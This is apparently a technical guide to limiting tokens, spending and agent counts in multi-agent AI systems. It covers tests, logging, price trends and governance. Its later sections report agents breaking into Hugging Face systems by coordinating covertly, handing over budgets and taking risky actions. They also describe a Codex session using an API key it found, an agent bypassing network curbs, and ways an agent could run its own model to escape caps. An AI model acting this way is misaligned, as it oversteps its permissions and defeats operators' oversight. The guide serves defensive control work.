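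Forcepoint chose the 500-call ceiling and the price of 2 cents per call for the demonstration, so the $10 cost is just their product. The simulation shows that the agent didn't stop on its own, but it doesn't show how much a real attack would cost, and Forcepoint said it hadn't seen one. A research assistant that stops after one call has done hardly any research, so the result doesn't show that ordinary work could be done within the same limits.

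### Testing the limits before a run

The tests need their own project or workspace with a small hard limit at the provider, so that a failed test can't become an overrun. They don't have to be expensive. Khan's comparison of agent frameworks on three providers cost about 18 cents.

It is best to first replace the model with a small program that answers every call with the same tool request. A real model may decide not to launch more agents, and the run would then look safe without reaching the limit. The program keeps making the request until the harness stops it.

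The table uses the cautious settings from earlier: one layer of subagents, three running at once, ten in total and 25 turns each.

| Test | Setup | Pass criteria |
| :- | :- | :- |
| A task that invites recursion | Every agent tries to launch five more on every turn. | No agent starts below the first layer, no more than ten subagents start, and the run ends with a report. |
| A tool that always fails | The tool returns the same error every time. A second run returns garbled output. | Each agent stops within 25 turns, and the gateway's count of calls matches the harness's. |
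| A burst of launches | One reply asks for 20 subagents. The budget covers one of them but not three. | In 30 trials, no more than three run at once and spending never exceeds the budget. |
| A resumed subagent | Three subagents finish and three more start. The orchestrator then messages the first three. | No more than three run at once, and the resumed agents' use counts toward the original budget and turn limits. |
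| A very low cap | The first cap is below the cost of one call. The second covers two calls. | No call goes out under the first cap and no more than two under the second. The harness doesn't retry, and it marks the result as incomplete. |

The garbled output matters because the step counter doesn't record some errors. In Khan's tests, one model often produced badly formatted tool calls. CrewAI, an agent framework, used up its internal retries on these errors, and all ten runs failed before its five-step limit could take effect. If software below the counter makes the retries, only a count at the gateway will include them all.

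The burst test can reveal a bug only if the budget is small enough for the subagents to exceed together. In Khan's test of code without a lock, three subagents spent 23 units each, or 69 in total, and exceeded a budget of 60. With a budget of 100, the same faulty code would appear to work. Even after 30 clean trials, a bug could still appear in up to about 11% of runs, so a busy system needs more trials.

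Claude Code will probably fail the resumed-subagent test without a hook that checks messages, because its documentation exempts resumed agents from the concurrency limit. The operator can add that hook or plan for more concurrent agents than the limit allows.

A test with a low cap shows whether the harness checks the budget before or after each call. Khan tested two common kinds of spending guard, a callback inside the agent's program and a LiteLLM proxy. Both checked after each call, and with Claude Haiku 4.5 both allowed spending to reach 168% of a cap of about half a cent. An operator who keeps such a guard should set the cap below the intended limit to allow for the overshoot.

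After testing with the stand-in, an operator should repeat the tests with the model that will do the real work. Khan gave AutoGen, another agent framework, a limit of four turns and compared its spending with the same half-cent cap. It spent 32% of the cap with GPT-4o mini and 908% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The turn limit worked both times, but it didn't limit spending. An operator who changes models therefore has to repeat the tests, and a harness update is also a good reason to repeat them.

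Each round should also include an ordinary task that ought to finish. Otherwise, a harness that refuses every call would pass most of the tests.

### What to log

FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, recommends collecting logs from every layer of a multi-agent system and raising an alert when spending suggests a runaway loop. Four kinds of record are particularly useful for this:

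- The parent of each agent lets the operator rebuild the tree and find out which agent started the growth.
- Tokens per branch add an agent's use to that of everything below it, so a small orchestrator with expensive descendants stands out.
- Launches per minute show a sudden expansion while there is still time to stop it.
- Repeated calls record how often an agent uses the same tool with the same inputs and gets the same result.

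The logs should also record each refused launch or call, with the limit that caused the refusal. The main failures leave different patterns:

| Failure | Pattern in the logs |
| :- | :- |
| Recursion | Chains of parents get longer, launches speed up, and many task messages resemble the parent's own task. |
| Small batches without end | One parent keeps launching agents. The number running stays flat while the total climbs. |
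| A failing tool | The same call and error repeat, and the context grows by about the same amount each turn. |
| A compaction loop | The context fills, shrinks and fills again, with the same file reads after each drop. |
| A source that keeps adding topics | The calls differ, but most come from one source and the list of unfinished work keeps growing. |
| A race between parallel calls | Several calls pass the check with the same recorded balance, and spending jumps past the cap at once. |
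| Resumed subagents | The number running rises above the cap without any new launches. |
| Calls from outside the harness | The provider's bill rises while the harness records little or no use. |

Users of several products have reported the repeated-call pattern. In *Agent enters infinite loop re-reading the exact same file range*, a Cursor user describes an agent that read one part of a file dozens or hundreds of times until the user stopped it. In *Codex agent stuck in infinite read/search loop ("Context automatically compacted") on macOS*, a Codex user reports that the agent repeated the same reads after every compaction. *Infinity request loop* describes Google's Antigravity resending one request until the credits ran out. These are individual complaints, but operators can watch for the same repeated calls.

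Stopping this kind of loop early saves most of the tokens it would use. Suppose the example agent starts repeating itself after turn 10. It will have read 360,000 tokens if the harness stops it after five repeats, but 2.95 million if it continues to its limit of 50 turns.

The right threshold for launches depends on the concurrency cap. If eight agents may run at once, more than eight launches in a minute means that either the cap isn't working or at least one agent started and ended within that minute. Agents that finish so quickly have often failed, and the orchestrator may be replacing each one with another that will fail in the same way.

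The harness's own count needs checking against the provider's bill, a comparison that would have exposed the scripts in the July case. A provider's usage figures can also be wrong or incomplete, for instance when someone cancels a reply before it finishes. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of what it charged for, and 666 of 1,000 sessions exceeded their cap, typically by a modest amount. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session exceeded its cap, by an average of 138%. In a matched simulation, correcting the count against the real bill every three calls reduced the average excess to 23%.

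Somebody has to receive the alerts and have permission to stop the run. Jyotika Singh, the Forcepoint researcher behind the simulation, wrote in a blog post quoted by SC Media that security teams rarely watch billing dashboards and finance teams rarely review how agents work. Both teams can therefore see signs of an overrun without recognizing it. A small team may only need to name one person for each unattended run and have the harness stop the run if that person doesn't respond.

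### When a cap stops useful work

Limits that prevent every overrun can still be too strict. When Khan divided a budget of 60 units equally among three subagents, each received 20. The code estimated that a call could use 31 units, so it refused all three. A shared counter with a lock also stayed within the budget and let one subagent run. Calls actually used 23 units, so two would have fit within the budget.

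Cautious reservations can have the same effect near the end of a budget. In another of Khan's tests, an agent had 40 small tasks and a cap of 5 cents. It completed 22 tasks and the harness refused the other 18, but the agent spent only 4.04 cents. All 40 would have cost about 7.3 cents, so the cap had to block some of them. However, the remaining money would have covered about five more at the average cost. The harness refused those because it was reserving 5.6 times what each call turned out to cost.

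The amount of budget left at a refusal helps to distinguish these problems. If runs often stop with a fifth of their budget unused, the operator should improve the estimates of token use or the way agents share the budget before raising the cap. If almost none is left, the cap may be too low.

To measure how often that happens, the operator can take a random sample of the runs that hit the cap, give each one more budget, and count how many finish. The sample has to be random because people will otherwise choose the runs that look promising. The harness also has to save each run's state, or the operator will pay for the first part of each run twice.

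The invented trial results used earlier to choose a cap illustrate how often a cap might stop attempts that would have succeeded with more tokens. With a cap of 4 million tokens, 45 of 100 attempts stopped without succeeding. Ten of those succeeded when the cap was doubled to 8 million, so the lower cap had wrongly stopped 22% of the 45. If doubling the cap again to 16 million let three of the remaining 35 succeed, the 8 million cap had wrongly stopped 9% of them.

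Giving 20 stopped runs another 4 million tokens each would cost at most about $43 at the example agent's prices. If four of them succeeded, the true success rate could plausibly be from 8% to 42%. The operator could use that estimate to spot a badly wrong cap, but not to choose between two similar ones. For an unattended nightly run, the operator can extend one or two stopped runs a week and collect the evidence gradually.

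A rule that stops repeated calls needs a separate check, because some repetition is useful. An agent may run the same tests after each edit or look every minute to see whether a build has finished. The operator can apply the rule to the logs of past successful runs and count how many it would have stopped. If the count is high, the rule should ignore calls whose results change and allow a longer wait for tools known to be slow.

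## Whether the limits hold when agents can get inference elsewhere

Token and spend caps restrict an agent only while its model calls go through an account the operator controls. An agent with access to processors or to somebody else's account can get inference that the caps don't count. A spend cap also depends on prices staying near what the operator expected, but in practice prices fall, so the same money pays for more work.

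### How much more a fixed spend cap buys each year

The research organization Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching a benchmark score fell over three years. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. Across six benchmarks and various scores, the factor ranged from 9 to 900 a year. The fastest declines came in the last year of the data, and Epoch AI says it is less clear that those will persist.

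*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a slower fall, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. It measures the cost of running a model on the benchmark, which depends on the number of tokens the model uses as well as their price. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds that the price per token for a given level of capability fell much more slowly, by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

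The table shows what each estimate would mean for a $100 cap:

| What stays fixed | Yearly fall in price | What $100 buys a year later, at the old prices | Time for a cap's buying power to double |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| The model (Zhu) | 7% | $107 | 10 years |
| Capability, averaged over models on sale (Zhu) | 40% | $167 | 16 months |
| Benchmark score, by the cost of running the model (*The Price of Progress*) | 5- to 10-fold | $500–1,000 | 4–5 months |
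| GPT-4's science score, by price per token (Epoch AI) | 40-fold | $4,000 | 2 months |

Part of the gap arises because the studies follow different models. Epoch AI tracks the lowest price for a given score, so one very cheap new model can change its estimate a lot. Zhu's index covers all the benchmarked models on sale, including many whose prices hardly change. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) reports results close to Zhu's, with token prices halving every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

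The choice of models can't explain the whole gap. When Zhu followed only the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price still fell by just 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level. So the period and the chosen score must also matter a great deal. Both figures are shaky, because only 14 models met the first level at the start and only 7 met the second.

A price per token also leaves out how many tokens a task takes. Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task and couldn't establish that it had fallen. This is weak evidence against a fall, because Zhu applied token counts from a single measurement in mid-2026 to every earlier month. Zhu also cites Emberson and Roodman, who found that the cost of completing tasks fell thirteenfold a year, and says that the index's data can't be used to test this.

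Meanwhile, the cost of running the most capable models is rising 3- to 18-fold a year, according to *The Price of Progress*. A team that always moves to the newest model could therefore get less done each year under a fixed spend cap, while an agent that needs only last year's capability can do more under the same cap.

### When to reset a cap

Falling prices are no reason to change a spend cap that is only meant to protect a bank balance. But if the cap also has to limit how much work the agents do, the operator needs to reset it when prices or models change.

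The best time to reset a money cap is when the agents gain access to a new model or the provider changes its prices. Fixed dates work less well because prices fall unevenly. In Zhu's data, half of the total fall in price came in two months: February 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini entered the index, and September 2025, when GPT-5 mini and nano did. The index didn't fall at all from January to July 2026. A quarterly check is also sensible, because the faster estimates imply that a cap's buying power doubles every two to five months.

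An agent that can choose its own model can run more copies under a spend cap by switching to a cheaper model, even if prices don't fall. A $15 nightly cap pays for nine of the example agents on Claude Opus 5.5 and about 190 on Claude Haiku 5.5. A spend cap meant to limit the number of agents therefore needs a list of permitted models or a token cap alongside it.

Better models let an agent do more within the same token cap, as AISI's hacking tests showed, but price changes don't. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites figures in which better hardware lowers prices by a factor of about 1.3 a year, and better algorithms lower them by a factor of about 3 for open-weight models. Better hardware makes tokens cheaper without making them more useful, so it loosens only money caps. Better algorithms can also loosen token caps, if a model needs fewer tokens for the same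 task. A token cap therefore needs resetting with each new model.

A money cap and a token cap can also start to allow different amounts of work when a provider changes only some of its prices. In the low-effort coding runs in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, output made up 3.6% of the tokens but 53.6% of the cost at the list prices for Kimi K3, an open model. If the price of output halved and nothing else changed, a money cap would allow 37% more work, while a token cap would allow the same amount as before.

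### Replacing hosted inference with an open model

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months rather than years. An agent that reaches its cap on a hosted model could therefore continue with a somewhat weaker one, if it can get the processors to run it. The first requirement is enough memory to hold the weights:

parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 = bytes of memory

Kimi K2, one of the models in Bai and colleagues' study, has about a trillion parameters, which take up 500 GB when stored at 4 bits each. A server with eight Nvidia H200 accelerators has 1,128 GB of accelerator memory. After the parameters and a small allowance for working space, about 600 GB is left for the agents' contexts.

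If each agent's context takes 5.9 GB, the average assumed earlier for the example agent, the server could hold about 100 agents at a time. If all the agents reached their longest contexts at once, it could hold only about 55. The accelerators would also have to be fast enough to run that many agents, which only a test can confirm. Kimi K2 is no longer the newest model in its line, and a model with twice as many parameters would leave room for fewer than 20 agents on the same server.

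Assuming each accelerator rents for $3 an hour, the server costs $24 an hour, or about 24 cents per agent with 100 agents on it. Each agent would cost $3.86 an hour on Opus 5.5 and 19 cents on Haiku 5.5. No provider counts the tokens used on the rented server, so an agent with a cloud account and no machine quota could switch to one and use its token budget only for the few calls needed to set it up.

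Infrastructure quotas therefore matter again when an agent can run its own model, even if the operator's normal work uses a hosted one. A quota of three H200s would prevent the agent from running Kimi K2 on the accelerators, because their combined memory is only 423 GB. It wouldn't prevent the agent from running smaller models. A model with 30 billion parameters needs about 15 GB at 4 bits and fits on a single gaming graphics card.

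An agent with a quota of zero accelerators could still run a large model slowly on an ordinary server. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its parameters for each token, so generating a token means reading about 16 GB from memory. A server that reads 400 GB a second could therefore generate at most 25 tokens a second, which is more than the 17 a second that one example agent writes, although it would process prompts far more slowly than an accelerator. A quota meant to prevent this has to limit memory as well as accelerators.

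Using somebody else's account takes even less hardware, because the agent needs only a working key. The Codex session that found a paid API key in a settings file used it without being asked. A machine quota doesn't help here. The operator has to keep keys out of the agent's reach and let the agent's machine connect only to approved addresses, such as the operator's own gateway.

### The Hugging Face incident

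In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation. The incident tests how much budgets restrict agents that act outside their instructions.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI's own researchers launched the agents in experiments that began on 7 July with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known software flaws. The researchers ran at least tens of thousands of agents in parallel, each supposedly isolated from the rest. About 1,200 found a way to leave one another messages through a shared internal service, and about 700 of those later took part in the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran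 on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Each agent had a budget. METR says the budgets varied and some were large enough for an agent to run for many days, but OpenAI had the exact sizes removed from the published report. OpenAI says the agents had a range of reasoning-token budgets, some far larger than its products allow. Neither METR's account of the events nor OpenAI's description of its test environment mentions a spend cap or a limit on the number of agents, so it is unclear whether either applied.

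The budgets limited individual agents, but the group kept working when an agent's budget ran out. The agent that started the main message board handed its notes to another agent that had the same task and much more of its budget left. The second agent then directed projects involving hundreds of others. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to it. Agents near the end of their budgets took on risky experiments to benefit the rest, since they had less to lose.

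A limit on subagents wouldn't have prevented this, because the agents hadn't launched one another. OpenAI gives its models an official tool for starting a small number of subagents. A harness can count those, but not helpers that somebody else launched and that an agent recruits by leaving a message.

A budget for the whole experiment probably wouldn't have stopped the attack either. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, the 700 attackers were no more than 3.5% of them. A budget large enough for the planned tests would easily have covered the attack, which used tokens OpenAI had already granted for something else.

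Smaller budgets for each agent might have helped more. OpenAI found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to join the message board. Most of the tasks they discussed there may have been impossible, since 93% of them were among the 198 tasks, out of 898 in the test, that no model had ever solved. An agent that can't solve a task as intended but has millions of tokens left can spend them looking for another way. But the test was meant to measure the models' full abilities, which small budgets would have prevented.

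Most of the activity ended early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. The cause isn't known, but METR thinks an outside process killed them. It saw no sign that the agents expected their budgets to run out together. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

The agents did get computing resources outside OpenAI's quotas. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and on a machine that another company's customer was renting. OpenAI's account doesn't describe any agent running a model on those machines, so the agents' inference still appears to have come from OpenAI. The company could therefore cut it off, and on 25 July it stopped all training and inference on the research model. Even on its own systems, OpenAI took time to find every version. Its teams had reported the whole model family shut down by 23 July,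 then found one more version in light use and shut it down on the 29th.

OpenAI plans to prevent a repeat with stricter network isolation, automated monitoring of the models' reasoning, and tools that can halt every test of a given type at once. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The plan includes no cap on tokens, spending or the number of agents. Its focus on isolation and monitoring seems right for this incident, because the agents' behaviour was far more unusual than the number of tokens they used. OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

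### Tests of self-replication

An agent that copied a model's weights to machines outside the operator's control and kept them running there would escape the token cap, the provider and the machine quota. AISI tested parts of this ability in *RepliBench* (2025), a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks cover getting money and computing power, obtaining weights, setting up a copy on new machines and keeping it running.

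Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 task groups. On the hardest versions of the tasks, that fell to nine groups. The models could rent cloud machines and copy weights that had only simple protection. They struggled to pass the identity checks that banks and cloud companies use, and to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

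AISI concluded that these models didn't pose a credible threat of self-replication. The tests covered the steps separately, so they didn't show that a model could carry out the whole sequence against real defences. They also measured only ability, not whether a model would try without being told to. The models are now well over a year old, so the results are a poor guide to what current models can do.

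The finding about identity checks is the most useful one for operators. These checks are controls on infrastructure, and passing them was among the hardest steps even for a model that could do most of the technical work. An agent that already has its operator's cloud account doesn't have to pass them, which is one more reason to put a quota on that account.

### Limits across a whole company

A company that runs agents at scale needs company-wide limits in addition to those for each team. Anthropic has had roughly 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform. If they were all like the example agent, they would read 3.5 billion tokens a minute and cost about $116,000 an hour at the list price of Opus 5.5. A group as large as the one that attacked Hugging Face would be just over 2% of them. A company-wide total can reveal runaway growth at that scale, but a few hundred agents doing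 the wrong work would barely change it.

Providers can also raise their limits for a customer. During METR's investigation, OpenAI raised the team's rate limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then to 400 million, enough for nearly 3,400 of the example agents. The team used about $400,000 of credits in six days, often running large nested trees of subagents to read the transcripts. The higher limits made the work possible in the time available, but the team couldn't check everything the subagents produced and expected some errors had got through.

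OpenAI applied a much broader limit in September 2026, after an agent in a training run got past a network restriction. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the company would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

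Pausing only inference that involves tools removes most of the risk from agents while other uses continue, because a model that can return only text to a reader can't launch agents, rent machines or run commands. OpenAI can do this because it hosts these models itself. A company can't pause a model whose weights it has already released, and its decision to pause its own models doesn't bind other companies.

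### Whether to monitor tokens or hardware

Governments could require limits like these instead of leaving them to each company. Providers would apply the quotas that Ansari describes, but each provider sees only its own customers' use. An agent with accounts at three providers could therefore get three quotas unless the providers shared their records.

Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that if a model needs a great deal of inference to do its best work, its weights are worth less to anyone who lacks the chips to run it. This applies to both stolen and openly released weights. Restricting access to chips would then limit what people, or agents, could do with weights that nobody can take back.

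Hardware is also easier to observe than tokens. Only a few companies make advanced accelerators, and running many accelerators takes a lot of electricity and cooling. A cloud company knows which customers rent accelerators even if it never sees their prompts. Tokens leave no such trace outside the system that processes them. They are also an awkward unit for a rule, because a token from a large model takes far more computation than one from a small model, and different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens.

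The weakness of monitoring hardware is that small groups of agents don't need much of it. At 100 agents per eight-accelerator server, as in the Kimi K2 example, the numbers would be:

| Agents running at once | Servers | Accelerators |
| -: | -: | -: |
| 100 | 1 | 8 |
| 700 | 7 | 56 |
| 30,000 | 300 | 2,400 |

An order for 2,400 accelerators would attract attention, but many ordinary businesses rent 56. A rule that applied only to large clusters would miss a group the size of the one that attacked Hugging Face. Hardware records also don't show what the chips are doing, so an inspector who found 56 accelerators would still need software logs to tell whether they were running agents.

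A limit on hardware also loosens over time as algorithms improve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates algorithmic progress for open-weight models at 3.22-fold a year on one set of science questions, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. If that rate carries over to agents' work, the same accelerators could do twice as much at a given level of capability after about seven months (4 to 19 months across the interval). A quota of eight accelerators would have to fall to four by then to allow only the same amount of work.
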